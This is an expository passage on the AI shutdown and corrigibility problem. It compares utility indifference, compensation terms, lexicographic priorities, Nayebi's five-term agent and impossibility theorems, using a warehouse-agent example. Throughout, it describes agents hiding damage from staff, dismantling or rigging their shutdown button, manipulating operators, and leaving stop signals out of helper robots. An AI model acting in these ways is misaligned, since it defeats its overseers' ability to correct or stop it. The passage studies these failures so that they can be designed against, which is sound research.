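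The compensated agent can know the true probability of a press and still choose as if a press were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and explain it with a coin. Someone who is certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who knows that it may land heads but will receive the same fixed sum if it does, whatever they have bet. The compensated agent resembles this second bettor. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that agents of these two types always behave alike if they can't influence the event.

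### Changing from one goal to another

Armstrong uses the same two terms to move an agent from any utility function to any other, so U_S can be a goal other than shutting down, for example a corrected version of a mistaken goal. Before the change, the agent pursues the old goal as if it would have that goal forever, even if that means putting something off until after the change. Afterwards it pursues the new goal, and at no point does it gain anything by hastening or preventing the change.

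Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert to people who look old enough to drink. Half of the concertgoers are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. People check 1% of the robot's decisions and take away a point for each mistake they find. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving somebody with a wristband and loses one for serving somebody without.

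If the robot maximizes the sum of the two rewards, it gives everybody a wristband, because everybody with a wristband is a customer later. This earns it an average of 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance. The designer can instead treat the move to the bar as a change of goal. When the robot moves, a correction cancels whatever it expects to earn at the bar, so extra wristbands no longer benefit it. It then judges by appearance at the door and later serves anybody who has a wristband.

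Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this arrangement is weak because the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full reward from the new goal, which they expect would make the correction more stable.

### Why the agent won't pay for a stop signal

The compensated agent also has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could program the machinery to halt safely when somebody presses the button, but this would take a little time and computing power. The agent won't spend either, even if U_S severely penalizes machinery that keeps running.

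The warehouse agent faces the same choice with its packing robots. A stop signal again lowers v_N from 100 to 95 and raises U_S from 0 to 100 after a press.

| | U_S after a press | f | Value of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the stop signal | 100 | 95 − 100 = −5 | 95 |
| Without the stop signal | 0 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 |

The agent gets more utility without the signal, even if somebody presses the button and the robots keep packing. The lower U_S reduces the penalty by the same amount, and the bonus is 5 points higher. Setting U_S to minus a million for runaway robots would only raise f by a million.

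Theorem 6 states this generally. Of two first actions, the agent always takes the one with the higher v_N, no matter how small its advantage or how much worse the shutdown it leads to according to U_S. Arbital's general lesson from the minus sign in f is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Arbital also notes that an agent able to modify itself would not keep its shutdown function, since the correction makes up for whatever goes wrong after the button is pressed.

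This follows from what the designer asked for. A U_N-maximizer certain that nobody will press the button would leave out the stop signal, so an agent that behaves exactly like one must leave it out too. The requirement to build only obedient helpers therefore conflicts with the requirement to maximize U_N otherwise, at least if "otherwise" covers everything the agent does before a press. Soares and colleagues don't say how much effort an agent should put into keeping shutdown working, but they reject an unlimited amount, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

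Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling less than the full reward, which would give the agent some reason to include the signal. If the designer lets the agent keep a share s of its U_S, a first action is worth v_N plus s times the chance of a press times the U_S expected after one. With a 50% chance of a press, the agent loses 5 points by including the signal and gains 50s, so it includes the signal if s is more than 0.1. But the agent now gains from being shut down. If displaying the breakages still loses it 10 points and raises the chance of a press to 90%, the agent displays them once s is more than 0.25. The designer again has to choose a number that depends on the scale of U_S and on the agent's options. If a press were only 1% likely, even keeping all of U_S would add just 1 point, and the agent would leave the signal out.

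Soares and colleagues think this problem will be hard to fix, because compensating the agent for utility it has destroyed is central to the technique. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a later construction and says it meets every requirement except the one about helpers, which an extension is meant to address.

### Pressing the button on bad news

The compensated agent can also raise its expected utility by arranging for the shutdown button to be pressed when things go badly. Soares and colleagues give an example in which U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the button on tails.

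If the agent just watches, the coin is equally likely to land either way when nobody presses the button, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and building the arm is worth 10.

The arm doesn't affect the coin. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction raises the agent's utility to the 10 points it would expect without a press, so the agent gets 10 points either way. The compensated agent would rig the button in the asteroid example for the same reason.

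This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because building the arm raises v_N. If the agent can observe only whether there is a press, v_N depends only on what the agent does. If other things are uncertain too, v_N also depends on which of them happen in the cases without a press, and the agent can influence that. Like the fixed-weight agent, the compensated warehouse agent would therefore gain by committing in advance to display the breakages on thin days.

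The agent also has a reason to stop people from pressing the button after good news. If an arm already presses it on heads, the button goes unpressed only on tails, so v_N is 0. Removing the arm raises v_N to 5. Soares and colleagues find this more worrying when a person, rather than an arm, presses the button. Suppose the agent expects its programmers to shut it down if it finds something that U_N, which may be mistaken, rates very highly. It then has an incentive to change the programmers so that they won't. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people will press the button for it.

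The compensated combination therefore fails the requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press, even though the agent won't sacrifice v_N to do either. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be. David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might help, and Olah and Taylor later tried this with an outside intervention on the button.

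### What the chance event prevents

Armstrong's original version, with the chance event on the wire, isn't open to the coin trick. The agent switches to U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. The bonus is then the U_N it would expect if somebody pressed the button and the wire blocked the signal. A first action is worth

P(not pressed) × E[U_N given no press] + P(pressed) × E[U_N given a press and a blocked signal],

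with every term depending on the action.

If the agent builds the arm and there is no press, the coin has landed heads and U_N is 10. If there is a press and the signal is blocked, the coin has landed tails and U_N is 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the coin. The bad outcomes still count because the agent has to consider what would happen if the signal failed.

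This works only if the agent can't influence the chance event. If it could make sure that somebody always pressed the button and that the wire blocked the signal only on heads, it would again expect 10 points.

Even if the agent has no such influence, it acts as if a shutdown signal never gets through. Soares and colleagues note that this leads it to take bad gambles. Suppose the wire blocks one signal in a million, and somebody offers the warehouse agent a bet that applies only if the button is pressed. The agent wins 10 points of U_N if the wire blocks the signal and loses 90 if the signal gets through. It considers only the blocked case, so it accepts, and it almost always loses when the bet applies. It may even seek a press so that the bet applies. If it has worked openly, it now values a press at 110 and no press at 100, so it presses the button itself if it can do so without losing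 any crates.

Sources disagree about whether this version makes the agent preserve shutdown in its helpers. Soares and colleagues write that it does, but the formula above doesn't contain U_S, so a stop signal that lowers U_N is still not worth including. Armstrong writes that an indifferent agent might not maintain the machinery for changing its values and might build subagents without it, though a small change to the method may fix this. The agent might also take the button apart if it needed the materials. Armstrong concludes that designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures.

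### Compensation that comes too late

Carey's agent with the sign error avoids its shutdown button for even a slight gain. It calculates its compensation only when it reaches a state where people can shut it down. The reward for shutting down therefore doesn't account for what the agent could have gained by avoiding that state, and if the agent does avoid it, the compensation never applies.

The 2015 correction has the same gap, because f(a1) takes the first action as given. It compensates the agent for a press that follows that action, but not for any U_N the agent gave up by leaving the button in working order. Suppose the warehouse agent can pack one more crate by using parts from the button, which makes a press very unlikely. Using the parts is worth 110 and working openly is worth 100, so the agent dismantles the button.

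Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The agent should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Compensation can remove the agent's incentive to avoid a press of the shutdown button, but it doesn't give the agent an incentive to keep the module.

### When the agent will obey

Carey and Everitt work out what else has to be true for a compensated agent to be safe to stop. They call a person "vigilant" if they ask for a shutdown whenever they would expect stopping the agent to turn out better than letting it continue. They show that four conditions are enough:

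- Whenever the agent's first action maximizes expected U_N given no request, the person remains vigilant.
- After any such action, the agent can still shut down fully, including any helpers it has built.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the person will ask for a shutdown and some chance that they won't.
- Shutting down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility.

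If these conditions hold and U_S penalizes failure to shut down heavily enough, the agent obeys every request it actually receives. Carey and Everitt call this result weak, because it doesn't cover requests that could arise only if something else changed the person's behaviour.

The first two conditions assume much of what a designer would want the button to guarantee. The agent that packs fragile goods while the staff are at lunch violates the first, because the best way to maximize U_N leaves the staff unaware of the damage. The agent that leaves the stop signal out of its robots violates the second. Carey and Everitt find that a rule using Olah and Taylor's outside intervention requires less here. It only needs some first action to leave the agent able to obey, because the agent then has a reason to choose that action. The third condition fails if the agent can make a button press certain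 or impossible, since one of the two expectations in f is then undefined. The fourth can fail if stopping at once is dangerous, as with a half-finished building.

Their counterexample shows why vigilance matters. An operator is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue, and asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation raises the U_N that the agent expects if no shutdown is requested, so the compensated agent manipulates the operator. It then does whatever the operator asks, but the operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. Their average utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down. The outside-intervention rule leads to the same behaviour.

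## Ranking shutdown above the normal goal

The compensated agent leaves the stop signal out of its packing robots because including it would lower U_N by 5 points. A designer could instead give shutdown strict priority, so that no amount of U_N can outweigh it.

A lexicographic order does this by giving each option two scores. The option with the higher first score ranks higher, and the second scores matter only if the first are equal, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Suppose the warehouse agent's first score is the chance that its robots would stop after a press, and its second is v_N. An option scores (1, 95) if it includes the signal and (0, 100) if it doesn't, so the agent includes the signal. It would still include it if that cut v_N to 1.

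Adding U_N to the first score multiplied by a large enough weight W can give the same ranking as the lexicographic order. If U_N always lies between 0 and 100, and different first scores are always at least d apart, any W above 100/d is enough. When the robots either certainly stop or certainly don't, d is 1, so a weight of 101 is enough. If the agent can also choose between a signal that works 98% of the time and one that works 99% of the time, d is 0.01 and the weight has to be above 10,000. No finite weight is enough if U_N is unbounded or if first scores can be arbitrarily close together.

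### Why a finite bonus can run out

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that ordinary utilities can't give a shutdown instruction the priority it needs. In the paper's model, a person tells a robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot then chooses a pair [a, x], where a is 1 if it shuts down and 0 if it doesn't, and x is what it does about its task. The robot must never block a shutdown the person has ordered, and never cause one when the person has told it to stay on. Its preferences about tasks must also be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

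Given this independence, the robot's utility has to be a sum of two parts, one for a and one for x. The part for a can't stay fixed, because a fixed preference for shutting down that outweighs any task would make the robot shut down even when told to stay on, and an equally strong preference for staying on would make it ignore orders to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus, γ, for staying on or shutting down, whichever the person asked for.

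The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If one task is worth between 0 and 100 points, a bonus of 101 is enough. But a robot that could finish three tasks by ignoring the instruction might gain 300 points, and one that could finish a thousand might gain 100,000. No finite bonus γ is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite γ doesn't work either, because obeying and earning 50 points would then be worth the same infinite amount as obeying and earning 100, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the better result.

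The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any other amount. Benavoli and colleagues use utilities that lack this property. Their robot has a pair of utilities, the first for following the instruction and the second for its tasks. It compares options lexicographically, using the second utility only to break ties in the first, so it obeys however many tasks are at stake and still prefers better work to worse.

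They would build the first utility into the robot and let it learn only the second from people's choices. If the training data don't record which instruction the person had given, the robot learns to prefer whichever option people chose more often, shutting down or staying on.

The case against ordinary utilities holds only if the number of tasks is unlimited. A designer who knows that the warehouse agent will work for at most 10,000 days and earn at most 100 points a day could use a bonus of just over a million points.

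### Why rewarding obedience is not enough

Suppose the warehouse agent gets 1,000 points on any day when it disobeys no shutdown command, whether or not anybody gives one, and that the shutdown payoff c is 0. The agent always shuts down after a press, so it collects the 1,000 points whatever it does first. Working openly is then worth 1,050, hiding the breakages 1,081 and displaying them 1,009, so the agent still hides the breakages. (This calculation is an illustration made up for the warehouse and doesn't come from any of the papers.)

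A larger bonus wouldn't help, because it would add the same amount to all three actions. A lexicographic order doesn't help either, because the three actions tie on obedience and the agent then compares their second scores.

Benavoli and colleagues' model has the same gap. The robot chooses after the person has given the instruction, so it can't affect which instruction it gets. They use "blocking" and "causing" a shutdown to mean disobeying a known instruction, which falls under the first of the five requirements. They acknowledge that they leave out time, and mention Thornley's point that an agent may accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the button later.

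The priority must therefore also cover keeping the button usable. Ranking a working button above U_N would stop the agent from dismantling the button for parts. The priority must also cover what the staff know, because an agent that hides the things it breaks leaves the button working but removes the staff's reason to press it.

### Nayebi's five terms

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop, proposes a ranking that covers all of this. The paper uses a version of the off-switch game in which an agent considering an action can disable its off switch and act, ask a person first, or shut itself off. If it asks, the person either lets it act or turns it off. Neither has to know everything about the situation, and the agent can send the person messages.

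According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent in the original off-switch game permits intervention only if it is uncertain about its own utility function and treats the person's choice as evidence about it. Nayebi's agent doesn't need this uncertainty. It maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, here in order of priority:

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| U1, deference | +1 for asking first, −1 for acting without asking or shutting itself off |
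| U2, switch access | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works |
| U3, truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| U4, caution | Minus the average change in a set of side measures, from 0 to −1 |
| U5, task | The ordinary task, from −B to B |

U2 and U4 measure change against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The side measures in U4 might include whether people can still shut the agent down and whether its five terms are still intact.

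Putting the weights α1 to α5 in descending order isn't enough, because several lower terms could together outweigh a higher one. Nayebi requires three gaps:

- α1 > α3 + ½α4 + Bα5
- α3 > ½α4 + Bα5
- α4 > (2B/s)α5, where s is the size of the smallest penalty U4 can give other than zero.

The proofs are in a longer version of the paper, where Nayebi (2025) derives the first gap by comparing the worst case of asking with the best case of not asking. An agent that asks but lies, causes the largest possible side effects and does the task as badly as possible scores α1 − α3 − α4 − Bα5. An agent that doesn't ask but does everything else perfectly scores −α1 + α3 + Bα5. The first score is higher exactly when the first gap holds. Similarly, the second gap makes telling the truth score higher than lying, and the third makes avoiding side effects outweigh any gain on the task.

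None of the gaps contains the weight on U2. In the one-round game, the agent can disable the switch only by acting without asking, which U1 already rules out.

For the warehouse, let B be 100, α5 be 1 and s be 0.01. Then α4 has to be above 20,000, and weights of 33,000, 23,000, 22,000, 21,000 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

Nayebi proves first that, with these gaps, every optimal agent in the one-round game asks first, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, causes no change in the side measures, and otherwise does its task as well as it can. The proof assumes that some truthful message has no side effects. A second theorem allows for errors in the agent's learned scores and in its planning. The chance of failure is then at most the total error times a constant that depends on the margin by which the weights satisfy the gaps. With the warehouse weights, guaranteeing a failure rate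 below 1% requires a total error below about 0.1 points, in a score that can exceed 50,000.

A corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial, since it still does harm if every action is harmful and the person approves them all. But Nayebi shows that the person's expected utility is at least neutral under Carey and Everitt's conditions that the person is vigilant and that shutting down does no harm on average.

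### Many rounds and helpers

In the longer game, the agent asks before every action and can create other agents. A third theorem bounds the chance that it ever lies, causes side effects or acts without approval. The bound requires each gap to leave a margin larger than the most the agent could gain or lose over all later rounds. The discount factor γ, which is what a point in the next round is worth now, must therefore be small. Nayebi finds that even in the best case, larger weights can provide these margins only if γ is below a third. With s at 0.01, γ would have to be below about 0.005, so the agent would hardly care about the next round.

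For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a narrower range. But if the designer clips every round in the same way, this also limits what the agent can gain by behaving well now, so it is unclear how clipping would restore the margins. The condition is sufficient for the proof and may not be necessary for good behaviour, but without it the theorem guarantees nothing about an agent that plans ahead.

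Nayebi also models the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. The bound on this meter is weak. Even if the agent never fails, the theorem only limits the chance of the meter passing 0.9 over 100 rounds to 99.6%.

### How the design does against the five requirements

The agent meets the first requirement because the rules of Nayebi's longer game end its activity after a refusal, so it can't ask and then ignore the answer. The theorems show that the agent won't avoid asking, but the designer still has to make refusals effective.

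U1 also removes the most direct way of causing a press, since the agent scores −1 for shutting itself off. But it can still influence the person through its choice of words. After it has satisfied the first four terms, Nayebi's proof has it choose the truthful message that maximizes

P(approval) × value of acting + P(refusal) × value of shutdown.

This is the switched combination again, with the same problem of scale. Suppose the warehouse agent can tell the staff only that the order will be ready by evening, in which case they approve 90% of the time, or can add that some goods will break, which cuts approval to 50%. If packing is worth 100 in U5 and shutdown is worth 0, the short message is worth 90 and the full one 50, so the agent leaves out the breakages. If shutdown is worth 200, the short message is worth 110 and the full one 150. The agent then mentions the breakages because it wants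 the staff to refuse, and it would prefer any true statement that alarmed them more.

Nayebi replies that U4 blocks statements that are true but mislead people into irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on the side measures. The suggested measure for shutdown is based on the most favourable case for reaching the off state, so it reflects whether somebody could turn the agent off, not how likely they are to do it. U4 would block the short message if a side measure counted intact goods, but a designer who had thought of breakages could have included them in U_N. The agent has no incentive to lie or to disable the switch, but it can still have a reason to prevent or cause a refusal unless U4 leaves it only one acceptable message.

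The design meets the fourth requirement by assumption, because Nayebi stipulates that any helper the agent creates inherits all five terms. This is simpler than giving the agent an incentive to build obedient helpers, but the designer has to enforce the inheritance. The design meets the fifth requirement only in the sense that the agent maximizes U5 after the other four terms, and after asking permission for each action. In the 2015 model, the agent can work without asking until somebody presses the button, which takes much less of people's time.

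Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. One action in these environments lets the agent replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Nayebi says the gaps between the weights avoid this result, but a weighted sum is also a single reward function. An agent that cared about later rounds would gain by replacing the whole sum with a larger constant, so the designer would have to make that action unavailable.

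### What nobody can check

Somebody might tamper with the agent and overwrite its five terms. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

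The result concerns arbitrary agents, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that a checker can efficiently test any agent over a limited number of steps. The test in the longer version of Nayebi's paper runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the measured rate of violations is below a quarter, so it would probably pass an agent that misbehaves once in a hundred runs.

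### Spending without limit on shutdown

Strict priority resolves every conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements in favour of the fourth. An agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" may check endlessly, a problem that Soares and colleagues warn about in a footnote.

Suppose the warehouse agent ranks the chance that pressing the shutdown button would stop everything above U_N. The chance starts at 99%, and each inspection of the button and the robots halves the remaining chance of failure. An inspection takes as long as packing one crate, and the agent has time for ten a day. Because every inspection makes a successful shutdown slightly more likely, the agent inspects all day and packs nothing. If the agent instead gives the chance of a successful shutdown a finite weight against U_N, it eventually stops inspecting. With a weight of 10,000, it makes three inspections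 and loses 30 points of U_N. With a weight of a million, it makes nine and loses 90.

The agent uses U_N only to break ties on the first score. If that score is an estimated probability, exact ties will be rare, and even a difference in the sixth decimal place will determine which option the agent chooses.

Nayebi replies that U2 rewards preserving access to the switch but not increasing it. If an agent raises the chance of a working switch from 99% to 99.5%, U2 penalizes it for departing from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The warehouse agent would therefore have no reason to keep inspecting. But a corrigible agent should repair a broken switch, and U2 taken literally penalizes this too, since the switch would have stayed broken if the agent had done nothing.

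U4 could still take up an unlimited amount of the agent's effort, because avoiding even the slightest side effect ranks above the whole task. Nayebi mentions a version of U4 that ignores changes below a threshold. This would let the agent do ordinary work, but the designer would again have to choose a number, and the agent could cause any side effect that stayed below it.

Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of killing somebody, so a robot that gave the rule strict priority might refuse to drive out for coffee. They reply that an instruction to shut down is much clearer, and that people can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an aircraft's autopilot. This is a good answer for their model, where the robot knows the instruction and either follows it or doesn't, so ties on the first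 score are common. It doesn't work for a priority on keeping the button usable, because that is a matter of probability, like the risk of driving. They leave open how to implement lexicographic utilities in a real system.

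## Checking a proposed combination against general results

Every combination so far fails at least one of the five requirements. A designer could test a new formula the same way, one example at a time, but some results cover whole classes of formulas and can show where a proposal will fail without working through examples.

### What "maximize U_N until the press" means

The compensated combination gives the agent a reason to build an arm that presses the button when there is bad news. Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein, who worked on the 2015 paper with Soares, whether every way of combining U_N and U_S must have such consequences, including ways that do more than add a correction term. The answer depends on what it means to maximize U_N until the button is pressed and U_S afterwards.

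In the three-step model, an agent's behaviour consists of a first action and a rule for choosing the second action after each observation. There is little to dispute about the second action, which should be the best one by U_S after a press and the best one by U_N otherwise. The first action is harder to specify, because the agent takes it before it knows whether anybody will press the button. The compensated agent picks the a1 with the highest value of

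E[U_N given no press ; a1].

If this is the definition of maximizing U_N before a press, it determines what the agent does in every situation, apart from ties. Many functions produce this behaviour, including a crude one that gives 1 point for taking exactly the actions described and 0 for anything else. Because the behaviour is the same, all of these functions, however ingenious, lead the agent to build the arm.

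The alternative is to define the requirement differently. Armstrong's original version, with the chance event on the wire, ranks first actions by a different quantity. Its agent gains nothing from the arm, but it does take bad bets. Whether that counts as maximizing U_N before a press is a matter of judgement that no theorem can settle, so Tegmark's question has a mathematical answer only after someone has decided which definitions are acceptable.

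### Listing the forbidden actions

The forum post *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* defines the demand with two lists. One contains the first actions that prevent the button from being pressed, and the other contains those where the agent presses its own button, directly or indirectly. The agent must take the first action with the highest expected U_N among those on neither list, then choose its second action by U_S or U_N as before.

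This definition also determines the agent's behaviour, and it is easy to write a function that produces that behaviour by giving 1 point for the best permitted first action followed by the right second action, and 0 for everything else. In the warehouse, a designer who lists hiding and displaying the breakages gets an agent that works openly.

Indifference to the button isn't sufficient for a solution, as the arm example showed, and it isn't necessary either. Suppose the designer gives the right behaviour only half a point when nobody presses the button. The agent then scores higher if someone presses it, but every listed way of causing a press scores 0, so the agent still works openly.

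The hard part is writing the lists. Packing the fragile goods while the staff are at lunch scores higher on U_N than working openly, so the agent does it unless the designer thought to forbid it. The post proves that no method of building U from U_N and U_S can work without the information in these lists. Suppose a method ignores the lists and, when both are empty, produces an agent whose first action is b. If the designer then adds b to the list of actions that prevent a press, the method produces the same agent, which still takes b although b is now forbidden.

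The post calls this proof trivial, and the proof allows the lists to contain anything, even working openly. If a designer defined prevention as lowering the chance of a press, the agent could work out the list from its own probabilities, and the proof wouldn't apply. But the post also describes an agent that makes people want to shut it down by behaving dangerously, and makes it harder for them to do so by breaking the operator's legs. These effects could cancel out and leave the chance of a press unchanged, so this definition would miss the attack.

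The post suggests relaxing the requirement that the agent get the most U_N available, which may make it feasible to teach an agent the lists during training. Thornley's doubts about trained aversions apply here too.

### Two conditions that conflict

Instead of listing actions, a designer might ask for two modest properties. The 2023 post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent with consistent preferences can have both in every situation:

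- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected U_N than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the odds.

An agent that breaks the first condition does its job badly even when the button isn't involved. An agent that breaks the second accepts a worse result whether or not the button is pressed, in order to make a press more or less likely.

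The conditions make sense for any event, and the proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can bet on the winner, but its designer wants it not to care who wins. A courier will carry the bet to somebody in either country. While there, he tries to persuade the king to surrender, and he is so eloquent that the country has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges a fee of 0.1 if the bet is against the country he visits.

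| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The second expected payoff, for example, is 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8.

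Suppose the agent plans to send a bet on Northland to Northland. The two conditions then require it to change its plan four times:

1. It prefers to send a bet on Southland to Northland. The odds of the war stay the same and the expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.8, so sane pure bets applies.
2. It prefers to send the bet on Southland to Southland. This saves the fee, so the payoff is 0.1 higher whoever wins, and weak indifference applies.
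3. It prefers to send a bet on Northland to Southland. The odds again stay the same and the expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.8.
4. It prefers to send the bet on Northland to Northland, which saves the fee again. This was its original plan.

No utility function can represent these preferences, because the score would have to rise four times and end where it started. The post shows that the same kind of cycle exists for every utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

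A commenter translated the story into one about shutdown. A victory for Northland stands for the shutdown button not being pressed, and sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that alarms people. Betting on Northland is like starting factories that would take a long time to wind down safely, and betting on Southland is like doing cautious work that people can interrupt without loss. The warehouse agent faces similar choices if it can display or hide its breakages and choose between one large order and several small ones.

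Another commenter suggested choosing at random between the two options with an expected payoff of 0.8, which leaves the two countries equally likely to win. This gives the agent a sensible plan in this example, but its preferences among the four original options are still circular.

Replacing weak indifference with a more natural condition doesn't help either. Under this condition, the agent is indifferent between two actions if they have the same expected U_N given a press and the same expected U_N given no press. Suppose action A is better than action B in both cases, and imagine a third action, C, with the same expected U_N as A in each case but the same probability of a press as B. Sane pure bets ranks C above B, and the new condition makes C and A equally good, so the agent must prefer A to B, as weak indifference requires. A commenter asked how to construct C. There may be no such action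 in a given situation, but the argument only requires that the agent's preferences would still satisfy both conditions if there were one.

### What the combinations give up

The compensated combination satisfies weak indifference but violates sane pure bets. It ranks first actions by expected U_N given no press, so it ignores what happens to U_N after a press. If a Northland victory again represents no press, the compensated agent bets on Northland because that pays 1.0 if Northland wins. The bet's expected payoff is only 0.1, although the agent could have had an expected payoff of 0.8 at the same odds.

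The post gives a more extreme case. U_N is the number of paperclips that exist a year from now, and the agent can make a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days, so it can't influence whether anybody presses the button. The compensated agent accepts the bet, no matter how likely somebody is to press the button.

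The switched combination can break both conditions. It too accepts the paperclip bet, since only U_S counts after a press. With a low shutdown payoff, it also hides its breakages, even if working openly would leave more crates packed both on days with a press and on days without one. So giving up sane pure bets is not enough to make an agent stop tampering.

*An Impossibility Proof* leaves open the possibility of solving the shutdown problem, and recommends looking for agents that break one or both conditions in limited ways, so that they remain safe or lose only a bounded amount of utility. The compensated agent doesn't meet that standard, because it will stake any amount on the button staying unpressed.

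### Whether these are the right conditions

Several commenters doubted that a designer should want either condition. One objected to indifference because a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly. Another thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down whenever its users want it to. A third replied that such an agent would have a reason to influence what its users want, either by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it is.

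Sane pure bets can also require terrible behaviour. In one commenter's example, an AI must make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises their intelligence but also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance that anyone presses the shutdown button is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets releases the virus.

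Another commenter didn't want an AI to plan for what it considers good outcomes after someone presses the shutdown button, and proposed counting only the cases where the AI stays on. Someone replied that this agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button.

These objections leave the proof intact but make it less discouraging. The virus example gives a designer a good reason to drop sane pure bets in its full form, as long as the replacement rules out ruinous bets. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* points out that forbidding every action that affects the chance of a press would also avoid the circle. But almost everything the warehouse agent does affects that chance, including how carefully it packs.

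### Thornley's six conditions

An agent might also avoid these problems by not having a utility function at all. Thornley proves a theorem that covers many such agents. As before, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the odds. The theorem concerns agents that satisfy six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
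| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on its other options |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it has tried to tamper, if everything else is the same |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care if probability moves between two prospects that it finds equally good |
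| Transitivity | If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one |

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it predicts without one to the outcome it predicts after one, and to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

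The warehouse example illustrates the proof if we assume that hiding the breakages no longer loses the agent any crates. Suppose the agent prefers a day's packing to a shutdown. By Backward Induction, it treats working openly as a 50% chance of packing, and it treats hiding the breakages as a 90% chance. The two indifference conditions imply that packing is equally good whether or not the agent has hidden anything, and that the same is true of shutdown. By Better Chances, the agent prefers the 90% chance to the 50% chance, so by Transitivity it prefers hiding the breakages to working openly.

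Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper concern expected-utility maximizers and show that some payoffs make a given act of tampering attractive. Thornley's theorem applies to a wider class of agents and establishes what they will do. For example, it covers an agent that gives strict priority to obeying instructions, unless the agent's ranking also counts tampering as bad in itself.

Thornley's second theorem shows how hard it is to build an agent that has no preference about being shut down. It adds a condition called Completeness, which says that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer when the runs have the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run,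 because two long runs that tied with it would also have to tie with each other, and the agent prefers the one with more facts. At most six pairs can therefore tie, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

A third theorem deals with agents that lose something by tampering. A useful agent must be patient enough to give up some results now for better ones later. Thornley's example is an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step, if that let it discover 101. A more patient agent will give up more to prevent shutdown.

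### Dropping a condition

An agent that leaves its button alone despite preferring one outcome must break at least one of the six conditions. Thornley finds no clear case of a condition that a useful agent could break and where breaking it would help keep the agent from interfering with its button. Better Chances, for instance, seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty.

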